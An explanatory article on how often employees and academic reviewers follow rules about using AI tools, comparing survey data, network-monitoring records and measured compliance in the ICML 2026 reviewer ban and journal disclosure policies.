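# Do workplace rules for using AI get followed when no reason is given?

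## What counts as a rule for using AI at work, and what counts as a reason?

An AI use rule is an instruction from an employer or other authority about which AI tools people may use for work, for which tasks, with which data, and with what checking or disclosure. Most of these rules concern generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, which produce text, images or computer code in response to a typed request. Several of these tools are free to anyone with a web browser, so staff can start using one before their employer has decided anything about it. Employers have responded with policies, some of which explain what each rule protects, while others give only bare rules, which are instructions without reasons, and rely on staff to follow them anyway.

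### The main kinds of rule

The bluntest kind of rule is a ban. In 2023, Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*).

Other organisations keep a list of approved tools, meaning AI systems that the employer provides or permits for work, and prohibit all others. Socitm, a British association for people who run public-sector technology, offers a policy template that works this way. Permission can also depend on an employee's department or job. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy (with Acknowledgment)*, a 2023 template for private employers by the American employment lawyers O'Keefe, Young and Morris, has the company record which departments and job classifications may use each tool. For example, a company could let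 its marketing team use a chatbot that payroll staff may not use.

Limits on data restrict what staff can put into a tool, typically with a rule such as "Do not paste client data into public chatbots." Governments can set these limits by security classification. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets staff put OFFICIAL information into public chatbots, subject to their agency's own policy, but nothing classified OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. Some employers require staff to anonymise data first, or to complete training before they get access. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of privacy and ChatGPT at work, lists both among the restrictions participants could choose from.

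Rules about checking and disclosure apply once the tool has produced something. Socitm's template requires staff to review every output for accuracy, fairness and bias before they use or share it. O'Keefe and colleagues require a manager's approval before anyone publishes AI-generated content, and a notice telling readers that AI generated it. Socitm requires less disclosure. Services that deal with the public must disclose their AI use, but employees do not normally need to label internal emails they draft with a chatbot.

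Rules for AI agents are less settled. An AI agent carries out tasks by acting in software, such as browsing, sending or editing files. Canale and Soulis describe agents that install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services with all the access rights of the employee who runs them. A rule about pasting works poorly for such a tool, because an agent with access to a client folder could send its contents to an outside service without anyone pasting anything. Socitm accepts that people cannot always review an agent's output in real time. Its template makes the organisation responsible for sampling, testing or auditing the results, with testing before launch and clear ways to override the agent for riskier uses. Employees may also be unsure what their tools are doing. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) reports that four of the ten people at a software company who answered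 an interview question about whether AI executed actions, and under what human control, did not know.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of AI for work outside the systems and processes that the organisation has approved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, used the term this way in a blog post of 7 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The agency treats it as a form of shadow IT, the older problem of staff using technology for business without the organisation's knowledge, such as personal cloud storage or unapproved messaging apps. The NCSC's 2023 *Shadow IT* guidance attributes most shadow IT to people trying to do their jobs with inadequate official tools, and describes it as rarely malicious.

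Shadow AI and rule-breaking overlap but are not the same. An accountant who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter is engaging in shadow AI, but breaks no rule if the employer has issued none and provided no tool. An employee can also break a rule while using an approved tool, for example by entering forbidden data or forwarding its output unchecked. A common statistic, cited by the NCSC, is that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. It can't be used as a count of breaches, because 28% in the same Microsoft survey also reported that their company provided no work-approved option.

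### Rule, reason, sanction notice, instructions

A written policy can mix four kinds of statement. The rule states what people must or must not do. A stated reason, given with the rule, explains what the rule protects or prevents. A sanction notice warns that the employer will look for breaches or punish them. Instructions for complying explain how to do the work without breaking the rule, often by pointing to an approved tool. Any of the last three can be added to the client-data rule.

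| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare rule | Do not paste client data into public chatbots. |
| With a stated reason | Do not paste client data into public chatbots. The company that runs the chatbot may keep the text and use it to improve its service, outside our control. |
| With a sanction notice | Do not paste client data into public chatbots. We monitor the network, and breaches may lead to disciplinary action. |
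| With an approved alternative | Do not paste client data into public chatbots. Use the company's own assistant, signed in with your work account. |

The reason in the table follows the NCSC's warning about consumer AI services, as reported in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. The sanction notice resembles one in Carmarthenshire County Council's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which warns staff of possible disciplinary action.

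A threat of punishment gives people a motive to comply, but it doesn't count as a reason here. If nobody ever checked, the threat would lose its force, while the stated reason would still apply because the chatbot company might still keep the client's data. Citing a law is harder to classify. Socitm's template forbids staff to enter confidential or personal data without authorisation and refers them to data protection law, but it doesn't describe, alongside the rule, what would go wrong if they did. An employee who already knows what the law is for may supply the reason, but anyone else learns only that there is another rule behind this one.

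People who write policies often don't clearly separate rules from reasons. *Wording Matters* (2026), a study of course policies on generative AI in education, sorts their contents into nine recurring rules, one of which is never to share confidential information with an AI system. The sample wording for that rule is only a warning that information students share "is no longer private" and may be used in ways they cannot control, so students have to infer the prohibition.

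The template by O'Keefe and colleagues contains all four parts. It prohibits staff from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information to an AI tool. A single sentence just above the prohibition gives staff the reason, that entering such information "could result in the disclosure of such information to third parties." A later section warns of discipline up to dismissal, and an earlier one explains how to find an approved tool and request access. The most concrete explanation of the harm, that a tool may train on what people type and pass portions of it to a later user, is in a drafting note for the employer, so staff won't see it if the company removes the notes before circulating the policy.

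A single workplace policy can give reasons for some of its rules and not for others. The B.C. government's *Policy on the use of generative AI* bars public servants in the Canadian province of British Columbia from putting confidential information into public tools like ChatGPT. It directs them to Copilot Chat, which the province has under an agreement with Microsoft. The page gives no reason for that rule and mentions no sanctions, although it refers employees to their general standards of conduct. It does give a reason for its rule on checking output, which is that the sources an AI tool provides may not be real or correct. It is therefore risky to classify whole organisations as ones that explain their rules and ones that do not.

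### How a rule fails

Suppose an employee pastes a client's accounts into a public chatbot. The employer may never have issued a rule against it, or the employee may have never seen the rule, misunderstood it, or forgotten it. Or the employee may have known the rule and understood that it applied, which would make this a knowing violation.

It is hard to tell from staff surveys whether a workplace has no rule or has one that staff don't know about. At the software company in Verì's study, 41 of 65 people were not aware of any AI policy, 18 were aware of one but unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew the policy and followed it. Verì cautions that these answers do not establish whether a policy existed. The form also had no option for people who knew the policy and broke it, so the results could not show knowing violations. *Chat First, Worry Later* compares 121 participants in organisations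 without a policy on ChatGPT with 103 in organisations that had one, but it relied on participants to describe their employer's policies, so some of the 121 may not have heard of theirs.

There is better evidence that people misread the rules. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, collected AI policies from clients who hire freelancers and showed them to 100 freelance workers. The workers consistently misjudged how much AI use the clients meant to allow, especially when a policy permitted AI only for some tasks. This was partly because they understood the word "minor" differently. Workers considered drafting an email a minor task, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. The gap may be narrower inside a company, where employees have colleagues and managers to ask, unlike freelancers.

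Sometimes the written rule is unclear. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) applied the written AI policies of Australian universities to set scenarios and could not determine an answer in 56 of 300 combinations (18.7%). Similar product names add to the confusion. The Australian Government warns its staff that Microsoft 365 Copilot is an enterprise tool and Microsoft Copilot is a public one, a distinction a busy employee could easily miss.

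Forgetting a rule leaves less of a trace. O'Keefe and colleagues end their template with a form on which staff confirm that they have read and understood the policy, and they tell employers that the signed form is evidence of this. But the form can't show whether staff still remember the policy after the day they sign. Knowing violations can be easier to recognise because people try to hide them. A participant in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, described being careful not to leave incriminating AI-generated material behind.

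A stated reason could help with some of these failures. It does little where no rule exists, and nothing for an employee who never opens the policy. It is more likely to help when employees misread a rule. For example, the client-data rule does not settle whether a free translation website counts as a public chatbot. An employee who knows the rule is meant to stop outside companies from keeping the text can work out that the website poses the same problem. But reasons can also mislead people. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that ChatGPT users could opt out of having their content used for training. An employee who has opted out might conclude that the rule no longer applies, even though the client's data would still be leaving the company.

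When employees forget a rule, a reason might help them remember it, though an on-screen reminder when they paste seems a more direct remedy. When they break it knowingly, whether a reason helps depends largely on their motive. According to the NCSC's guidance on shadow IT, staff may not realise they are putting the organisation at risk, and a reason could correct that. The guidance also describes staff who lack adequate tools. An explanation does not give them one, so the last version in the table, which offers an approved alternative, looks more useful to them than the version with a reason.

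### Three ways to measure compliance

Researchers can ask people what they did, look at what computer systems logged, or run an experiment.

Self-reports can cover AI use on a personal phone that no company system monitors, and asking people is the most direct way to learn whether they knew a rule and why they broke it. But self-reports depend on memory and candour. In Verì's study, a member of the company's staff conducted every interview, and only people who were available and willing took part. Employees interviewed by company staff have some incentive not to admit a breach. People who have misread a rule may also sincerely report that they follow it.

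Network records are an organisation's logs of which services staff reach and what they send. They do not depend on anyone's honesty, but they have gaps. Canale and Soulis point out that a company can see chatbot use in a browser wherever it can see web traffic. With an agent, the network shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it. Network monitoring also misses laptops outside the corporate network and AI models that run entirely on the user's machine. Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs on the laptop itself, and in their tests about one scan in three caught an agent that was active only intermittently. A list of visited sites does not show whether client data went into the chatbot. Finding that out requires a system that inspects the content, and even then the log does not show whether someone broke the rule knowingly or misunderstood it.

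Experiments are the best way to find out whether a stated reason makes a difference. Companies that explain their rules may also offer better training and tools, so a simple comparison between companies might not isolate the effect of the explanation. Researchers could instead assign employees at random to the four versions in the table, give everyone the same task with a client file and a chatbot, and count how many paste from the file into the chatbot. Each version should differ from the bare rule in only one respect. If a version added both a reason and a sanction notice, researchers couldn't tell which one had changed people's behaviour. Hwang and colleagues asked their 100 freelancers how they interpreted each policy and what they would do under it, but people do not always act as they intend. Recording actual pasting avoids that problem, though a short task with an invented client puts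 people under less pressure than a real deadline would.

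## How often do employees break AI rules?

Surveys give very different answers. Almost one in ten UK workers told the consultancy Deloitte that they had used an AI tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, found that 44% of employees who use AI had used it against their employer's policies. Anagram, which sells security training, reported that 45% of employees had used banned AI tools (HR Dive, August 2025). *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reported that 66% of office staff surveyed for the software company PagerDuty had used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it.

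| Survey | Respondents and date | What they reported doing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, in Claims Journal | 25,000 people in the UK; published September 2026 | Using an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries; November 2024 to January 2025 | Using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% |
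| Anagram, in HR Dive | 500 full-time US employees; published August 2025 | Using banned AI tools on the job | 45% |
| PagerDuty, in Janke | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US; April 2026 | Using AI tools at work despite believing that company policy did not permit them | 66% |

The Melbourne study surveyed more than 48,000 people, including students and people without jobs. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, more than 32,000 of them were workers, and the 44% covers only the workers who use AI. The 44% is also the oldest of the four estimates. Gillespie and colleagues collected the answers online, from representative research panels, almost two years before Deloitte published its results.

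### All workers, or only those who use AI?

The share of workers who break AI rules depends heavily on whether a survey counts all workers or only those who use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page adds that 32% used it at least a few times a week. If ten people in a workplace of 100 with these rates had used a forbidden tool, and all ten were daily users, the rule-breakers would be 10% of all workers, 19% of those who use AI at least a few times a year, 31% of those who use it at least a few times a week, and 63% of daily users.

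| Who is in the denominator | People | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 10% |
| Those who use AI at least a few times a year | 53 | 19% |
| Those who use AI at least a few times a week | 32 | 31% |
| Daily users | 16 | 63% |

The rate for the same ten people can be close to Deloitte's or to PagerDuty's, depending on who counts as an AI user. The example is extreme, because in a real workplace some of the rule-breakers would be occasional users. But researchers do define AI users differently. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) count only people who use AI for work at least once a month, and find that 45% of US workers do.

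The surveys' different denominators explain only part of the gap between their estimates. Gillespie and colleagues found that 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work, so their 44% of AI users is about 32% of all employees. Deloitte's figure appears to be a share of all workers, 63% of whom had used AI at work. If so, it is about 15% of AI users. In Anagram's survey, 78% of employees said they used AI tools, which would make its 45% about 58% of users. PagerDuty's 66% is harder to convert, because Janke describes it once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. Even as shares of AI users, the estimates range from about 15% to 58% or more.

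### What each survey counts as a breach

Some of the remaining gap comes from wording. Anagram's figure is about the use of banned tools. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often they had used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines, which could also include entering forbidden data into an approved tool or skipping a required check. Deloitte's wording is broad in another way, because it can cover tools that an employer disapproves of but has no rule about. That should have raised Deloitte's figure, but it is the lowest of the four, so wording can't be the whole explanation either.

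Reported rates tend to be higher when surveys use the word "unapproved" rather than "banned". According to a chart heading in the same Claims Journal article, nearly a quarter of UK workers use "unsanctioned" AI tools, more than double the share who had used a banned or disapproved one. In Microsoft's survey, which also concerned unapproved tools, the figure was 71%.

PagerDuty's question comes closest to measuring knowing violations, because it concerns what employees believed when they used the tool. But employees can be wrong about company policy. The 66% would include someone who used Copilot in the mistaken belief that the company prohibited it, which shows a willingness to break the rules but isn't a violation. It would leave out anyone who broke a ban they had never heard of.

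All four headline figures count anyone who has ever done what the survey asked about, so one lapse in 2023 counts the same as a daily habit. Such a figure can keep rising while behaviour improves, because past breaches still count. Of the 44% in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 13 percentage points were employees who had broken policy only rarely, and 31 were employees who had done so sometimes or more often. HR Dive reports that among the 45% in Anagram's survey who had used banned tools, 26% had done so in the past week and 12% in the past month. If those are shares of the 45%, about 17% of all employees had used a banned tool within the month. If they are shares of all employees, which would also fit the total, the figure is 38%.

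PagerDuty surveyed only large companies, which may have raised its estimate. The share of workers who had used AI in ways they believed were against policy rose to 72% at organisations with 1,500 or more employees. Large companies are more likely to have a formal AI policy, so their staff have more rules to break. But fewer workers at the larger organisations had entered customer data into public AI tools (27%, compared with 40% at smaller ones). A company could therefore have more rule-breaking by PagerDuty's measure and less of the harm that many of the rules are meant to prevent.

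People may also hide breaches from a survey company. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous to encourage honesty, but warn that their figures may still be too low because respondents like to present themselves well. In the survey, 47% said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of colleagues using it inappropriately. Under-reporting could explain the gap, but so could several employees hearing about the same colleague.

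Surveys can also overstate rule-breaking. Janke reports that 48% of employees who used AI outside company policy faced formal consequences, such as warnings or disciplinary action. If this applies to the whole 66%, nearly a third of all respondents had faced such consequences. That seems too high for behaviour that people often conceal, and 39% of respondents said they would rather use AI without telling anyone. Some respondents may have interpreted the questions too broadly, in which case the 66% could also be too high.

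### Who paid for the numbers

Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Anagram sells security training, and its chief executive called the results a "wake-up call" for employers. PagerDuty sells software for managing IT operations, and Janke ends by advising executives to move staff onto "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". Deloitte and KPMG both advise companies on adopting and governing AI, though neither is mainly a security vendor. KPMG helped fund the Melbourne study, but the university's researchers designed it, ran it and analysed the results.

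Commercial interest is a reason to put more weight on the Melbourne study, which published its questions and the full spread of answers. It doesn't make a number wrong, though, and the four surveys differ in too many other ways to show how much sponsorship matters. Anagram's 45% is almost identical to the Melbourne figure, but this is weak corroboration because the two surveys used different denominators and asked about different behaviour.

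### What network records show

Netskope, which sells security software, publishes an annual report based on its customers' anonymised traffic. The 2026 edition covers October 2024 to October 2025. In the average organisation, 3% of generative AI users committed a total of 223 data policy violations a month by sending material such as source code, health records or passwords to an AI application. Only 15% of people on these networks used AI applications in a given month, so roughly one person in 220 violated a policy.

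This figure is far below any of the survey estimates because it covers one month instead of an employee's whole experience with AI, and it counts only breaches of data rules that software caught. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for generative AI applications, so an employee there could paste in a client's accounts without the breach being recorded. The figure is also an average, and organisations varied widely. In the quarter of organisations with the most incidents, 13% of AI users were involved, and incidents averaged 2,100 a month.

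Violations doubled over the year, while the prompts that staff sent to AI applications rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month in the average organisation. Violations per prompt therefore fell by about two-thirds. Netskope attributes the slower rise in violations to poor detection, and argues that the true exposure is worse than its count. This is plausible, but it also favours buying more detection software. Employees may also have become more careful, or found more harmless uses for the tools. The records don't show which of these explanations is correct.

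Netskope reports that the share of generative AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%. Over the same period, the share using accounts that their organisation manages rose from 25% to 62%, and the share switching between the two rose from 4% to 9%. But the total number of users tripled, so the number of people engaged in shadow AI still grew. An organisation that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have ended with 300 users, about 141 of them on personal accounts.

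People often misquote another figure from network records. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) states that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on their corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier. The full report defines regular use as reaching an AI platform at least once every 15 days. The figure covers all AI use, "authorized or not", so it includes employees who use only the company's own assistant. The confusion started with Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which states in a summary line that use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. Further down, the press release correctly describes the 45% as frequent use of AI tools.

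The better figure for shadow AI in Verizon's report is the share of users who reach AI services from corporate devices through non-corporate accounts, which fell from 72% to 67%. If that share applies to regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly used AI through such accounts, up substantially from about 11% the year before but still well short of 45%. The data security firm Cyberhaven tracked AI use across hundreds of companies and found a similar share, with a third of employees using AI through personal accounts, according to Claims Journal. Both figures measure shadow AI rather than how often employees break rules.

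Network records from different companies can disagree as much as surveys do. Netskope found 15% of people using AI applications each month, while Verizon found 45% using them at least every 15 days. Cyberhaven classed almost 40% of interactions with AI as involving sensitive data, whereas Netskope's 223 violations were about 1% of the average organisation's prompts. The last two figures differ partly because sending sensitive data is not always a violation, since an employer may allow it in an approved tool. The companies also monitor different customers, and organisations that buy monitoring software may differ from other organisations.

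These systems miss AI use on personal phones, and rules about checking and disclosure are even harder to monitor because traffic logs don't show whether employees follow them. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 57% had concealed their use of AI or presented its output as their own work. Only some employers have rules against such conduct, so these percentages don't measure how often employees break rules, but they suggest that data leaks may be a small part of the problem.

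Unlike the surveys, the records show how unevenly breaches are spread across a workforce. Verizon reports that companies that monitor data leaks have consistently found violations concentrated in a small group of people, and Netskope's 3% fits this. The breaches that software detects seem to come mostly from a few people who commit them repeatedly. Surveys that count everyone who has ever broken a rule make breaches look like ordinary behaviour, and minor or occasional ones may be.

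### How many employees know the rules?

Employees cannot knowingly break a rule they have never heard of. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees whether their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, 41% reported one that guided its use, 6% reported a ban, 34% said there was none, and 19% did not know. At the large companies in PagerDuty's survey, a much higher share, 86%, believed that a formal AI policy existed.

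Employees may know that an AI policy exists without knowing what it requires. In PagerDuty's survey, 29% were unsure whether their own use of AI was permitted. Only half of employees consider their employer's AI policy "very clear", according to a report by the careers company Resume Now, cited by HR Dive. Half of the AI users in Deloitte's survey said they had received no formal guidance or training. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that one in five US employees were unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI tools, and they could hardly know which tools it had approved.

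Breach rates are a poor measure of defiance. In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees who use AI had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 44% said they had gone against a policy. The two groups probably overlap. An employee who used a chatbot for months before learning that the policy prohibited it could truthfully report a breach without having knowingly broken a rule.

Gillespie and colleagues also compared employees by the kind of policy they reported. The study counts behaviour such as uploading company information or copyrighted material to public tools as contravening policies. This behaviour was most common among employees whose employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those with a policy guiding its use (56%), those who were unsure (38%), and those with no policy (33%). The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

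The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the figures cover only employees who use AI. Suppose a company with 100 employees bans generative AI, and 80 of them obey by not using AI at all. The other 20 use AI, and 14 of those break the ban. The survey would show a breach rate of 70%, even though 86% of staff had complied. Bans could still be ineffective, but to show that, researchers would need to include people who stopped using AI or never started. Some of these people appear in the Melbourne study, where 27% of employees never use AI at work. Of those, 14% gave as a reason that AI tools were not approved or allowed, or about 4% of all employees.

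Other explanations are possible. Employees who know the policy can more easily recognise that they have broken it, and some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already misusing AI. The 33% among employees with no policy is also a reason to be cautious about the measure. Some of them may have broken older confidentiality rules, but others may have uploaded a document that nobody had told them to keep out of a chatbot.

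None of these sources records whether the employer gave a reason for its rules. Gillespie and colleagues separate guidance from bans, but they group companies that explained why client data must stay out of public chatbots with companies that only stated the rule. PagerDuty asked employees whether they believed their AI use was permitted, which doesn't show whether they knew why it might not be. Netskope and Verizon can detect an upload but not what the employee had read beforehand. The 44% and the 66% could therefore consist mostly of people who broke unexplained rules, or mostly of people who had heard the explanation and broke the rules anyway.

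## What happens when compliance is measured instead of asked about?

Peer reviewers, journal authors and lawyers submit written work that stays on file, so researchers can search it for signs of AI rather than rely on what people admit. Most of these people don't work for the organisation that sets the rule. Reviewers are usually unpaid, and a journal can't dismiss an author. But the rules resemble workplace policies. Some conferences ban reviewers from using AI, most leading journals require authors to disclose it, and courts expect lawyers to check what it produces.

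### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest conferences in AI research. Its reviewers read submitted papers and recommend which to accept. In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. In 2026, it ran two policies at once. One kept the ban, and the other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

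ICML asked reviewers which policy they wanted. Of the 16,824 who answered, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy, and 50% were willing to follow either (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The organisers state that they put nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy under the ban (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Some reviewers had less choice. Authors who insisted on AI-free reviews of their own paper had to accept the ban if they also reviewed for ICML. Kim and colleagues also count 486 reviewers who joined late and had to follow it. Still, the great majority of reviewers under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept it.

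The organisers hid a machine-readable marker in the papers. When an AI model wrote a review, the marker tended to leave a recognisable trace in it. The organisers found the trace in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban, and a person checked each of those reviews. Kim and colleagues estimated the probability of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000.

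ICML requires each submission to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers had been named this way. The organisers rejected the 497 papers that had named them, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews showed the trace.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total. This understates the rate of rule-breaking, because roughly 34,000 of the total came from people under the permissive policy. The 795 are 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews from people under the ban. The share of people who broke the rule is higher, since about 63% of ICML's 17,886 reviewers were under the ban and the 506 are roughly 4.5% of them.

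Even 4.5% is a lower bound. The organisers acknowledge that their method may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses" of AI, and the ban covered much more than that, including asking a chatbot to explain a theorem. The method also seems to have missed much of the AI use under the permissive policy, where it flagged only 2.9% of reviews, although 91.5% of the reviewers who answered a later survey said they had used AI.

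### Four measures of the same ban

The trace was one of four measures of how well reviewers kept to the ban, and the four disagree widely.

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Share breaking the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory statement on the review form | Everyone who submitted a review | 0% of reviewers |
| Trace from the hidden marker | About 53,000 reviews | 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 732 reviewers, none of whom ICML had caught | 22.5% of reviewers |
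| Commercial AI-text classifier | A sample of reviews of papers under the ban | 47.8% of reviews not classed as human-written |

The 0% comes from the review form in ICML's reviewer instructions. To submit a review, each reviewer had to affirm that they had "fully complied" with the policy, so the 506 presumably did too. Some of them may not have known which policy applied to them, since almost 10% of the reviewers who answered the survey didn't. But ICML displayed the policy in each reviewer's account and repeated it on every paper, so many of the 795 reviews were probably knowing violations, although the organisers make no judgement about anyone's intentions.

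Kim and colleagues ran the survey in July 2026, about two months after the review period. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) said they had used AI anyway. The true rate should be higher, because ICML did not invite the reviewers it had caught breaking the ban. Including them would raise it to about 26%, if the people who answered were typical of the rest. That is a big assumption, since only about 7% of reviewers took part, and those with an award for excellent reviewing were overrepresented. Adjusting for the awards barely changed the 22.5%.

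People admitted to far more rule-breaking than the marker detected. The survey covered any use of AI, while the marker, like Netskope's software, could detect only some kinds of violation.

Kim and colleagues got the highest figure from Pangram, a commercial classifier that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classed 52.2% of the sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. The other 47.8% aren't all violations, because ICML's ban exempted inadvertent AI use in spelling and grammar checkers, and a review cleaned up with one of these might count as mixed. The classifier also can't detect a reviewer who used AI only to understand the paper. The true rate of rule-breaking is uncertain, but probably much closer to the survey's figure or the classifier's than to 1.5%.

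### Did the ban change anything?

The ban reduced AI use, according to the best comparison available. ICML took reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through the classifier. It found signs of AI in 64.6% of reviews under the permissive policy and 51.8% under the ban, a reduction of about a fifth.

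Self-reports suggest a much larger effect. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% reported using AI, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. But the survey groups weren't random, and people who wanted to use AI tended to end up under the policy that allowed it. Reviewers under the ban also had more reason to conceal their use. On the other hand, the classifier could be understating the effect. If the ban mainly stopped people from using AI as a reading aid, the text of their reviews would look the same as before.

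Reviewers who had chosen the ban followed it somewhat better. The classifier labelled 59.0% of their reviews as human-written, compared with 47.4% for reviewers who would have accepted either policy and ended up under the ban. Agarwal and colleagues had let people opt in hoping for this effect. But people who prefer a ban probably use less AI anyway, so choosing the rule may not have made them more likely to follow it.

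The permissive policy also prohibited some uses of AI, and 36.5% of the reviewers under it reported at least one prohibited use. About 24% had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16% had used it to draft an outline or part of the review. Many reviewers said they were unsure which kinds of help were allowed, much like the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study who misjudged policies that allowed AI for some tasks. A total ban is easier to understand, which may be one reason fewer people reported breaking it.

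### What reasons did the reviewers have?

ICML's policy page gives four aims for its rules. Three are reasons for a ban: keeping human assessment a crucial part of reviewing, respecting authors who do not want their papers fed to a language model, and upholding the integrity and transparency of peer review. The other aim, meeting reviewers where they are in their use of AI, is a reason for the permissive policy, so a reviewer under the ban who read the whole page would also have found an argument against it.

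The organisers gave a fuller explanation two months before reviewing began. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) describe warnings from senior researchers that reviews get worse when reviewers delegate them to AI, and that authors lose trust in the process. The statement on the review form includes none of these reasons. It refers to the policy and warns that violations can lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own papers.

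A reviewer could therefore have read several reasons for the ban or none. ICML did not record who had read what or vary the wording, so the case can't show whether the reasons made a difference. But it shows that many people will break a rule even when most of them have agreed to it, the reasons are one click away, and the penalty is severe.

The survey also asked reviewers who had not used AI why they hadn't, and 609 answered. The most common reason, given by 61.7%, was that they were following the policy. Far fewer mentioned concerns that could have been reasons for the policy, such as keeping their judgement independent (22.2%), and only a small number mentioned confidentiality. People could give more than one reason, and those who cited the policy may have been thinking of the penalty. But if their answers are accurate, the rule itself influenced more of them than any single argument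 for it.

The trial did not support the warning that AI makes reviews worse. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, rated reviews 0.08 points higher on a five-point range when a paper was under the permissive policy, but the difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared randomly assigned reviewers on the same papers. The trial is a weak test of the warning, because many reviewers under the ban used AI as well. The aim of respecting authors' wishes does not depend on these results, since an author can object to AI reviews even if they are just as good.

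### Journals that require authors to disclose AI

The largest study of AI rules in any profession concerns academic journals. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (PNAS), He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. They estimated how much of the writing came from AI by comparing how often certain words appeared in the papers with how often they appear in human and AI-generated text. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy. AI use rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

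This comparison doesn't show that authors ignored the rules, although the title suggests they did. Of the 3,585 journals with a policy, 3,556 require authors to disclose AI use and only 27 prohibit it. Nearly all of the journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so authors could all follow a disclosure rule without using AI any less. An author who polishes a paper with ChatGPT and declares it has complied fully, but He and Bu's method would still count the AI text.

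The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which He and Bu acknowledge. They did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some papers in the "policy" group may be older than the rule. Almost 800 more journals adopted a disclosure rule between January and October 2025, so the group without a policy was also changing. The method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, which matters for any journal that permits only polishing. Many authors also write a paper before they decide where to send it, so the journal's policy can hardly have influenced the draft. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that having a policy did not visibly discourage authors from using AI.

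He and Bu's count of disclosures is better evidence about compliance, because the rules require disclosure. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for which they had the full text, 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They estimate that by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

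This ratio probably overstates the number of breaches. Some of the 40 papers appeared in journals that had no rule. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect them through the submission system or a cover letter, where readers never see them. Authors may also have thought that light editing did not need a declaration. Even so, these problems would have to be enormous for one in 40 to be consistent with good compliance. He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose their use of AI because they fear being judged for it.

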